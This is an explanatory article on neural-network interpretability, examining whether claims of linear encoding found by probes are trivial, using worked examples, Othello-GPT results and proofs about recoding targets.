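# The triviality objection to claims of linear encoding in neural networks

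## What does it mean to say that a network encodes something linearly?

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. For each input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, or h, which has hundreds or thousands of entries in current language models. The entries are unlabeled, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside networks, try to work out what information they carry, such as which animal a photograph shows or where an object is in a room. Researchers say that a network encodes a quantity linearly when a linear map can recover it from h, which means multiplying the entries by fixed weights, adding the results and then adding a constant.

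The broader conjecture that networks generally store information linearly is called the "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A researcher who claims that a network encodes a quantity linearly also chooses how to write that quantity down. According to the triviality objection, if any choice is allowed, anything recoverable can be made to look linearly recoverable.

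### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a target quantity, y, from h. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activations, pairs each one with the true value of y, and fits the probe to these pairs without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced linear probes under that name, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

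A linear probe has the form

ŷ = Wh + b

where ŷ is the prediction, W a matrix of weights and b a constant. If h has 500 entries and the target consists of two numbers, W has 2 × 500 weights, and each predicted number is a weighted sum of the 500 entries plus its own constant. Researchers often fit a nonlinear probe alongside, usually a small neural network, which can also multiply entries together or bend them.

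Whether the simpler probe is enough matters because the same information can be easier or harder to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a page of raw code from an image file. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person decide whether to run. Similarly, each layer of a network computes its activation from the previous one, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. It can, however, make the information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the category of the picture. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and the one on the last block of layers was wrong 31% of the time.

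Those error rates come from images that the probes had not seen during fitting. This matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its examples. Testing on held-out examples only partly guards against that, because in text the same word may appear in both sets and a probe can memorise the word's label. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes a control for this problem by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They gave words random labels, trained the same kind of probe on them and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, which is one reason researchers put more trust in a linear probe's success.

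### Predicting a number and choosing a class

Some targets are numbers, such as a position or a date. Predicting them is regression, and the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that does no better than always predicting the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R². *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction study, examined a network that models an agent moving between two rooms. A linear probe for the agent's position, fitted on 80% of 4,000 frames and scored on the rest, reached an R² of 0.9977. A nonlinear probe reached 0.9994, so the linear probe missed very little that the nonlinear one captured.

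Other targets are classes, such as the colour of a disc on a board. For these, the probe computes one linear score per class, using one row of W for each, and predicts the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The scores need not equal any particular values, since only their order matters.

Classification is an easier test for a linear probe to pass than regression. Suppose an activation is a single number, h = x³, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best linear probe for x gets an R² of 0.84, because x is not a linear function of h. If the target is only whether x is positive, a linear probe on the same activation is always right, since x³ is positive exactly when x is. "Linearly decodable" can therefore mean different things for two targets that sound alike.

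### The researcher chooses how to write the target

An object's position on a flat surface can be described by coordinates x and y, or by a distance from the centre and an angle. Each pair determines the other by a nonlinear rule: x is the distance times the cosine of the angle, y is the distance times the sine, and the distance is the square root of x² + y². (The centre has no angle, so a convention has to supply one.) The two pairs are different target parameterizations of the same position. A recoding is a rule that rewrites a target's values as other values, and it is invertible if the original values can always be recovered from the new ones.

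Suppose that the object is equally likely to be anywhere in a disc around the centre, that angles run from −180° to 180°, and that the activation has just two entries. A short calculation gives the R² of the best linear probe for each target:

| Target | Activation consists of x and y | Activation consists of distance and angle |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0.54 |
| distance | 0 | 1 |
| angle | 0.54 | 1 |

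Distance has a zero in the first column because the best linear probe predicts the average distance everywhere. Every point in the disc has an opposite point at the same distance from the centre. A linear function of x and y differs from its value at the centre by opposite amounts at these two points, so any slope only adds error. A nonlinear probe could compute the distance exactly from x and y.

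The angle poses a different problem because it jumps from 180° to −180° along one side of the disc. Replacing it with its sine and cosine removes the jump, and the R² for each rises to 0.89 in the first column. If the object moves only on a circle around the centre, both R² values rise to 1, because sine and cosine are then y and x divided by the radius.

Only nonlinear recodings of a target can change whether its encoding is linear. If Wh + b predicts a length in metres, 100Wh + 100b predicts it in centimetres. Any other linear recoding, with or without a constant shift, can also be matched by changing W and b.

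Something close to this example occurs in a real language model. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a map with 1,024 places and trained a small model on sentences that gave the distance and compass direction from one place to another, but never coordinates. A linear probe on the activation for each place's name recovered the place's x with an R² of 0.97 and its y with 0.99. To predict the distance between two places, they joined the two activations end to end. A linear probe on the result reached an R² of only 0.20, while a nonlinear probe reached 1.00.

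Xia and colleagues suspect that the failure to read out distance linearly may be partly due to how they joined the activations. But the geometry alone is reason to expect a failure, because the distance between two points is not a linear function of their four coordinates, whatever order they are listed in. The training text used distances and directions throughout, yet the linear readout worked for x and y, so a linear probe can find a fact in a different form from the one in which the network received it.

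The list of candidates can also include unfamiliar ones. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small networks that learned to predict the next step of a random walk on a grid, where the walk had to end at a set point after 20 steps. The obvious variables for describing the walker's situation are its coordinates, x and y, and the number of steps so far, t. In the networks' middle stage, linear probes cleanly recovered x/t, y/t and the logarithm of t.

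Real activations also have far more than two entries, so one activation can contain x, y and the distance at once. A linear probe's success with one parameterization therefore does not rule out success with another. If it recovers x and y, that does not by itself show that the network uses x-y coordinates.

### Other things that "linear" can mean

In the literature, "linear representation" covers several ideas besides the linear readout. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, call the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". An older idea is the constant offset: the difference between the activations for "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for the change of sex. In another version the activation is a sum of feature directions,

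h = c + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

where each v is a fixed vector for one feature, such as "this text is about dogs", each x says how strongly that feature is present, and c is a constant. Veitch (2023), in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, pointed out that such notions have no obvious connection with one another. Veitch's group did connect the offset, the readout and the practice of steering a model by adding a vector to its activations, but Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only a network's last layer.

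The sum and the readout really do come apart. Take three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, with at most one feature present at a time and at full strength. The activation is then one of four points: zero, or the tip of one of three arrows. The points are all different, so anyone who looks up the point knows which feature is present. Now ask for a linear probe that outputs 1 for the first feature and 0 otherwise. The output at zero forces the constant b to be 0. The outputs for the other two features then force the weights to be 0 as well, because those two arrows point in different directions and between them span the plane. The probe outputs 0 everywhere and misses the first feature. (As a classification task the problem is easy, since a threshold halfway along the first arrow separates it from the rest.)

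*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on how many entries a layer needs to store m features when at most k are present at once. With nonlinear decoding, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Linear decoding requires at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k), which is far more when k is large.

A linear readout also doesn't measure how much of the activation the target accounts for. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden numbers through a fixed nonlinear function, fed the result to small networks, and ran linear regressions in both directions. A linear probe predicted the hidden numbers from the activation with an R² near 1, even in untrained random networks, once they were about 100 units wide. Predicting the activation from the hidden numbers gave an R² of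 about 0.2 in wide random networks and 0.99 in networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights. In the random networks, the two numbers could be read out linearly, but most of the variation in the activation was not a linear function of them.

The triviality objection is aimed at the readout, the claim that some W and b recover the target from h.

### When a claim is definite

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. They say a claim becomes testable only once it names the model, the place in the model where the activations are taken, the feature specification, and the distribution of inputs used to average the error. The feature specification consists of the values the target can take, the rule that gives each input its value, a measure of error, and the largest average error that still counts as success. The network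 encodes the feature linearly at that place if some W and b keep the average error of Wh + b within that limit. For classes, if each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the average error is one minus the accuracy.

By this standard, "the layer encodes position linearly" is several claims. On the disc, with an activation made of x and y, the layer encodes x and y linearly but not distance and angle. Whether it encodes the sine and cosine of the angle linearly depends on whether an R² of 0.89 is good enough, but if the inputs come from a circle instead, it does so exactly. The network is the same in every case. Similarly, whether researchers found a linear encoding in Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, depended on how they labelled the pieces.

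Lee and colleagues also distinguish the claim that a representation has formed from the claim that the network uses it. A representation has formed if a linear map can recover the feature from the activation. The network uses it if altering the activation in a specified way while the network runs changes the output as it would if the feature had changed. A good probe score supports only the first claim, because fitting a probe never involves the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports probes that decode a target well along directions that fail the second test.

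The four-part definition was partly meant to close a loophole. Many papers rely on the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, and a defender of it can answer any counterexample by redefining the feature afterward. Under the four-part definition, redefining the feature creates a new claim that has to pass its own test, so the change can't go unnoticed. But the definition doesn't limit the rule that gives each input its value. A researcher whose probe fails for distance and angle can try x and y, then sines and cosines, then more unusual functions, and each attempt is a properly stated claim.

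## How did a change of target make Othello-GPT's board look linear?

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which a second attempt to find a linear encoding succeeded. In 2022 the researchers who built the network concluded that it stores the state of the game board nonlinearly. In 2023 another group defined the target differently and fitted linear probes to the same network, and the probes classified more than 99% of the squares correctly.

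### The game and the network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Those discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who has no such move loses the turn (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*), so the players do not always alternate.

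A disc can flip several times in a game, and one move can flip discs on the far side of the board. A disc's original colour is therefore a poor guide to its present colour, and working out the colours from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network with eight layers, and 512 entries in each activation, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received the squares in the order the players filled them and had to predict the next one. The training data contained no board, rules or colours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open on a particular one of the four possible first squares. That copy's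 top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### Probes for black, white and empty

A network that predicts legal moves this well might encode the state of the board. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty.

The linear probes did poorly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong even in the best layer. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time, but the same kind of probe on the untrained network was wrong on only 27.6% of squares in that layer, so training had improved the linear probes by about seven points. An untrained network still passes on traces of its input, and a linear probe can use them to tell whether a square is occupied, since that depends only on whether its move is in the list. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes these probes as close to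 random, which is fair only if "random" means the untrained network.

The nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong on 26.2% of squares in layer 7 of the untrained network and on 1.7% in the trained one. The comparison matters because a nonlinear probe might work out the board by itself from the traces of the moves, but then it should have done so on the untrained network too. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", and they also found that editing it changed the moves the network predicted.

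The baseline rules out a probe that does all the work, but not one that does the last step.

### Mine and theirs

The clue to the new target came from a single neuron. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move.

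Nanda next fitted one linear probe for colour on the odd-numbered moves and another on the even-numbered moves. Each was nearly perfect, and the weights of one were almost the negative of the other's. A probe for all moves has to use a single set of weights, so the two patterns cancel.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, turned this into a new target with the classes mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. (Later papers often write "theirs" for "yours".) On Li and colleagues' network, the accuracy of linear probes rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%. The outcome had been in doubt. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg,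 who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a nonlinear representation.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network of the same design and compared the two targets layer by layer. The table gives their accuracies in percent, next to those of the original study's nonlinear black/white/empty probes.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) |
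|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

Linear probes trained on black/white/empty labels have nearly the same accuracy in every layer. With mine/yours labels, linear probes improve with depth, and in every layer they do better than the nonlinear probes did with black/white/empty labels. Hazineh and colleagues found a linear mine/yours encoding even in a network with a single layer. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) again reports 99% accuracy for linear probes with mine/yours labels.

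None of this refutes the 2022 measurements. Linear probes for black and white still fail. Nanda and colleagues probed the same activations for a different target, and they say their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

The new target also suits the network's task better. The network has to predict legal moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. So it only needs to know which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. Li and colleagues had labelled the discs black or white, as a person looking at the board would.

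### Colour, turn and exclusive-or

The relation between the two targets fits in one line. For an occupied square, let c be 0 if the disc is black and 1 if it is white. Let t be 0 if black is to move and 1 if white is. Let r be 0 if the disc is "mine" and 1 if it is "theirs". Then

r = c ⊕ t

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Disc | Player to move | c | t | r |
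|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 0 | 0 | 0 (mine) |
| white | black | 1 | 0 | 1 (theirs) |
| black | white | 0 | 1 | 1 (theirs) |
| white | white | 1 | 1 | 0 (mine) |

When black is to move, r equals c, and when white is to move, r equals 1 − c, which is why Nanda's two probes were near negatives of each other.

The formula also explains why a linear probe for colour does so badly even when the activation contains all the information it needs. Suppose r and t are two of the activation's entries. The four possible cases are then the corners of a square, with black at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and white at the other two. No straight line separates the black corners from the white ones. A line can classify three of the four correctly, but the usual fitting method adjusts the probabilities that the probe assigns to each class, and if the four cases are equally common, the best fit gives black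 and white equal probability everywhere.

This roughly predicts the observed accuracy. About 46% of the squares in random games are empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right on about 46% + 27% = 73% of squares. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues reached about 75%.

A nonlinear probe has no such trouble, because

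c = r + t − 2 × max(0, r + t − 1)

and a hidden layer of the kind Li and colleagues used can compute that maximum. Nanda suspected that their nonlinear probe had done just this: it read out "white is to move" and "this disc is mine" and combined the two. If so, the nonlinearity was in the last step, which the probe carried out, and not in the way the network stored the facts.

### How much the placement of discs explains

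A linear probe that gets three quarters of the squares right can still seem to have found a weak linear encoding of black and white. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) tested that interpretation on the network that Li and colleagues had released, by measuring how well simple facts about the moves predict the board without the network. The richest set of facts included whether a square had been played, by which player and how long ago, but not which discs had been flipped, so it amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

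Garg calls the accuracy of a predictor fitted to these facts a floor. A probe's score is evidence that the network has computed any flips only if it is above this floor. The accuracies below come from games Garg held out from fitting.

| Target | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, which is set by a flexible nonlinear predictor that is given who placed each disc but nothing about flips. Even a linear predictor given the same facts scored 0.76, slightly above the probe. The probe's score is therefore no evidence of a linear encoding of the current colours, though it does not prove that the probe was reading off who placed each disc. For mine and theirs, the linear probe covers 92% of the distance between the floor and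 a perfect score, so the effect of the flips must be available to it.

The floor depends on which facts are used to compute it. With only the move number and the position of the square, it drops to 0.62, and the linear black/white probe scores well above it. Including a rough guess at the flips would raise it above 0.80.

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached an accuracy of 0.892, well short of the original study's 0.983. The gap probably reflects the probe's training data and not the network, which is the same in both studies. Garg fitted each square's probe on only about 4,700 positions, fewer than the original study used, and regards the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. The small sample did no visible harm for mine and theirs, where the nonlinear probe scored 0.985. The exclusive-or is a likely reason for the difference. For black and white, the probe has to learn from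 few examples to find two facts among 512 entries and combine them, while for mine and theirs there is nothing to combine. Measured from the same floor, the original 0.983 would cover about 90% of the distance to a perfect score, much like the linear probe for mine and theirs.

### Why the turn has to stay

Replacing black and white with mine and theirs is not an invertible recoding, because a disc labelled "mine" may be black or white, depending on who is about to move. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the mine/theirs labels unchanged, so those labels alone do not determine the colours.

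It becomes invertible if the turn is kept alongside. Applying exclusive-or with t a second time undoes the first:

r ⊕ t = c ⊕ t ⊕ t = c

The pair (c, t) determines the pair (r, t), and vice versa. This is a joint recoding, an invertible rewriting of the target together with another variable. All 64 squares on a board share the same t, so the r values and one extra bit are enough to recover every colour.

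The network has to work out the extra bit, which is whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues assume that black moves at odd-numbered steps and white at even-numbered ones, as do Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg. After a skipped turn that rule gives the wrong player, and the list of moves doesn't show that a turn was skipped. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those that followed a skipped turn, so the network evidently does more than count moves.

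Even if the network keeps t alongside r, a linear probe cannot compute the colour c, as the four corners show. The pairs (r, t) and (c, t) hold exactly the same information, but the probe can read all of the first pair and only t from the second. As with the object on the disc, whether the board looks linear depends on which of two equivalent descriptions the researcher picks.

Nanda and colleagues extend this point beyond Othello. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects. The force depends on the square of the distance between them, and one neuron's value is that square. One researcher could call the neuron a nonlinear encoding of distance, and another a linear encoding of distance squared. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

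Nanda found the new Othello labels by following a clue from a neuron, not by blind search, and the symmetry of the rules gives a reason for them, though the researchers appreciated it only in hindsight. But a researcher can fit a probe to new labels without a clue or a reason. Relabeling the board raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to over 99%. If some relabeling would do the same for anything a nonlinear probe can decode, then a linear probe's failure shows only that the researcher has not yet found the right labels, and its success may show little more than that the researcher has found them.

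## Is it true that any decodable information can be made linear by rewriting the target?

Any decodable information can be made linear by rewriting the target if the target completely determines the activation, meaning that any two inputs with the same target value produce the same activation. If anything else also affects the activation, this is generally false. Both results have short proofs. Most claims that researchers make about real networks fall under the second case, though the triviality objection sounds unanswerable if one considers only the first.

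### The objection and where it comes from

Suppose some probe, however complicated, recovers a target y from the activation h. According to the objection, there is then an invertible recoding T such that

T(y) = Wh + b

for some weights W and constant b. Because T is invertible, T(y) carries exactly the same information as y, so the network encodes that information linearly. The same reasoning applies to everything a probe can recover, so "the network encodes this linearly" tells a reader nothing beyond "a probe can recover this".

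Several authors have made parts of this argument. Nanda and colleagues gave the example of a neuron that could count as a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of its square. Lee and colleagues tried to rule out "post hoc redefinition of features", which is cruder than an invertible recoding because a defender of the weak hypothesis only has to declare that the awkward feature was never one of the "some features" it covers. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) criticised the idea that networks work entirely with features stored as directions. In the discussion below the essay, Smith wrote that one could rescue the idea with a vaguer definition of "feature", and called this "a common move".

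Statisticians met a similar problem much earlier with maximal correlation, the highest ordinary correlation that two quantities can reach when both are rewritten with any functions. Domanovitz and Erez (2019), in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*, recount the standard complaint that it "equals one too easily", which goes back to a footnote by Alfréd Rényi. In their example, two large whole numbers share their last binary digit and are otherwise independent. Rewriting each number as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd produces a correlation of 1, although knowing one number tells you almost nothing about the size of the other.

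The triviality objection requires the recoding of the target to be invertible, which "even or odd" is not, and allows only a linear map on the activation. The objection's scope depends on both requirements.

### The case where it is true

Let s be the full state of the input, meaning everything about it that can affect the activation, and write h = g(s), where g is whatever the network computes. Assume that different states always give different activations. Then g is itself an invertible recoding of s: it rewrites each state as a list of numbers, and the list determines the state. Take T = g. Then

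T(s) = g(s) = h

and a linear probe can read off T(s) by copying the activation, with the identity matrix as W and zero as b. The R² is exactly 1.

The recoding in this proof is the network itself, and the proof assumes only that the network doesn't lose s. The proof would therefore work equally well for an untrained network, or for an encryption program whose output is stored as a list of numbers. If researchers may recode s this freely, no experiment on a system that preserves s could refute the claim that the system encodes s linearly.

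The new target can be a single number rather than a long list. If there are finitely many states, it can be a weighted sum of the activation's entries, T(s) = w·h. Two states get the same number only if w is perpendicular to the difference between their activations. For each pair of states, the weights that satisfy this condition form a flat slice with zero volume in the space of possible weights. Finitely many such slices still have zero volume, so a randomly chosen w avoids all of them and gives each state its own number.

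For example, suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a dog and (1, 1) for a horse. A linear probe with weights (1, 1) outputs 1 for both the cat and the dog, but a probe with weights (1, 2) outputs 1 for the cat, 2 for the dog and 3 for the horse. The second probe perfectly recovers the rule "cat = 1, dog = 2, horse = 3", which is a lookup recoding, meaning an arbitrary table of new values.

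### Why language models meet the premise

The proof assumes that different states give different activations. The transformers that power chatbots read a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from the activation at the last one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in these models, any two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token.

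In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights. The network's operations are real-analytic, so this function is too, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same activations.

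The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method. Each step stretches and bends regions of weight space but, except on a set with no volume, never flattens a region that has volume into one that has none. Because the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

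The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. Exceptions can be built by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors in the model's input table. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the activations of two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

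A prompt determines every fact about itself, such as its language, its number of vowels and whether the argument in it is valid. By the theorem, the activation at the last token determines all of these too. Being decodable in principle is thus an extremely weak property, and it is little indication of how hard the decoding would be. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts with an algorithm that uses the activations at every token and runs the model on one candidate token after another until the activation matches.

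So the objection is correct about one target, namely which prompt the model received. Some recoding of the prompt is linear in the activation, and if the numbers have unlimited precision, that recoding can be a single number.

### A worked example

The effect of a recoding is easy to see when the target y takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often and the activation is a single number. One imaginary network stores y³. Another looks up y in an arbitrary table and stores the number listed there.

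| y | Network that stores the cube | Best linear prediction of y from the cube | Network that uses the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −2.09 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.09 | 2 |

When h = y³, the best linear probe for y multiplies h by 34/130, where 34 is the sum of y × y³ over the five values of y and 130 is the sum of the squared cubes. Its R² is 34² / (10 × 130) = 0.889, where 10 is the sum of the squared y values. If the researcher changes the target from y to y³, the R² becomes 1.

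For the network that uses the table, the sum of y × h is −2 + 0 + 0 − 2 + 4 = 0, so the best linear probe predicts 0 for every input and gets an R² of 0. But the table is an invertible recoding of y, and with the table's values as the target, the R² is again 1. Recoding the target can therefore raise a probe's R² from 0 to 1 without changing the network or the information the target carries.

### When something else changes the activation

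In the worked example, only y affects the activation. Researchers rarely ask about such targets. They ask, for example, whether a sentence is in French, and two French sentences have very different activations. A nuisance variable is anything that changes the activation while the target stays the same.

With nuisance variables, an invertible T with T(y) = Wh + b exists exactly when some W meets two conditions:

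- W erases every difference between activations that share a value of y, so that W(h − h′) = 0 whenever h and h′ come from inputs with the same y.
- W keeps different values of y apart, so that Wh ≠ Wh′ whenever the values differ.

Both conditions are necessary. If T(y) = Wh + b, then Wh must be the same for all inputs that share a y, because T(y) has only one value for each y. Wh must also differ between different values of y, because otherwise T would not be invertible. The conditions are also sufficient, because when they hold we can define T(y) as the value of Wh shared by all inputs with that y. The first condition gives T(y) a single value for each y, and the second makes T invertible.

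The conditions let us check a case without trying recodings one by one. W must map to zero every difference between activations that share a value of y, and therefore every linear combination of those differences. If these differences span the whole activation space, W must be zero and no recoding works.

Exclusive-or is the smallest case in which W has to be zero. Let the activation hold two bits, h = (p, q), and let the target be their exclusive-or. The inputs with target 0 are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which differ by (1, 1). The inputs with target 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ by (1, −1). W must map both differences to zero, and together they span the plane, so W is zero. The activation determines the target completely, and a small nonlinear probe would always get it right, but no invertible recoding of the target makes it linear.

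If the activation has a third entry that holds the exclusive-or, the differences between activations with the same target become (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and a W that reads only the third entry maps both to zero. So the linear claim is true of a layer that has computed the exclusive-or and false of a layer that contains only its two inputs, even if the researcher may choose any invertible recoding of the target.

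The same is true of the object on a disc. If the activation consists of the x and y coordinates, the points at a given distance from the centre form a circle, and a linear function that is constant on a circle is constant on the whole plane. No recoding of distance is therefore linear in the activation, whether it uses the square, the logarithm or a lookup table. No recoding of the angle is linear either if the object can be anywhere on the disc, because points with the same angle lie on a ray, and a linear function that is constant along rays in every direction is constant everywhere. On a single circle, the angle determines the activation, which is why recoding the angle as sine and cosine worked there.

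In a real network, every change of wording changes hundreds or thousands of activation entries. Suppose the activation has 4,096 entries and a researcher has 4,097 French sentences. Unless their activations happen to lie on a common hyperplane, the differences between them span the whole space, and no recoding of "is it French?" is exactly linear. An exact linear encoding of a broad target therefore requires the network to confine all other variation to directions that don't affect the target's linear readout.

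Real probes settle for approximation, and there is an exact answer to how much a recoding can help there too. For a target recoded as one number, the highest R² that any recoding can approach is

best R² = maximum over w of Var(average of w·h for each y) / Var(w·h)

where Var stands for variance. The numerator measures how much the probe's output differs between values of y, and the denominator measures how much it varies overall. For a fixed w, the best recoding gives each value of y the average output of the inputs that have it. For exclusive-or, the average activation is (½, ½) for both values, so the best R² is 0. For distance on the disc, every circle has its average at the centre, and the best R² is again 0. For the angle it is 8/9, or 0.89, which is what the sine and the cosine already achieve.

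*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) ran a search of this kind on the language model Llama 2-7b. The method looks for the functions of a target that a linear probe predicts best. It requires each function to have variance 1, because a constant would otherwise be the easiest to predict, and penalises functions that bend sharply. One experiment used activations for the names of 29,503 songs, films and books, with their release dates as the target, and held back half of them for testing. In every layer, the function that the probe predicted best was very close to the release date itself, so recoding the date gained almost nothing. For 17,381 places in the United States, however, the search found a function of location that the probe predicted better than either latitude or longitude.

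Modell's search continued to further functions, each uncorrelated with the ones before, until the held-out R² stayed below zero. So there were many functions of the date that a linear probe couldn't predict at all. The smoothness penalty rules out arbitrary tables, so the search tests only reasonable recodings.

Requiring linearity can also limit how a target may be rewritten. Suppose that y = Wh + b and the activations h fill a region that extends in every direction of activation space. If a recoding T(y) is also linear in h, then T must be a linear map plus a constant, because any change in h that leaves y unchanged also leaves T(y) unchanged. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar fact when it describes brain circuits by a few hidden variables computed from the activity of many neurons. Any invertible rewriting of those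 variables works equally well if the computation may be nonlinear, but only invertible matrices remain if it must be linear. Yao and colleagues make the corresponding point about rewriting the activations, which is that the more rewritings count as mere changes of description, the fewer properties anyone can attribute to the representation.

### Two values, and named classes

For a target with only two values, recoding gains nothing at all, with or without nuisance variables. Call the values 0 and 1. Any recoding satisfies

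T(y) = T(0) + (T(1) − T(0)) × y

because the formula gives the right result at both values and there are no others to check. So every invertible recoding of a two-valued target is a rescaling plus a shift, which leaves the R² unchanged. Many of the best-known claims of linear encoding concern such targets, for instance whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive, and recoding the target alone cannot make any of them succeed or fail.

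Renaming classes doesn't make them easier to decode linearly either. An invertible recoding of class names only permutes them, and permuting the rows of W and the entries of b in the same way produces a classifier with exactly the same accuracy. No renaming of black, white and empty could have helped the linear probes that failed on Othello-GPT.

### Recoding several variables together

The recoding that helped in Othello-GPT combined the colour of a disc with whose turn it was. A joint recoding like this can always succeed if the activation determines all the variables involved, because the proof with T = g then applies to s, the combination of y and every nuisance variable.

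The rewritten variables are then linearly encoded, but the original target y need not be among them. In Othello-GPT, whether a piece is "mine" or "theirs" (relative to the player to move) turned out to be linearly encoded, but whether it is black or white was still encoded nonlinearly.

The objection therefore proves that some description of the same total information is linear. The claim that a layer linearly encodes the colour of a disc, or the exclusive-or of two bits, is more specific and can be wrong. Switching between these two claims without saying so can mislead readers, because after a joint recoding the probe predicts a different quantity.

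### A recoding is an output function in disguise

An equation shows what researchers add to a linear probe when they recode its target freely. If T is invertible, then

Wh + b = T(y) is equivalent to y = T⁻¹(Wh + b)

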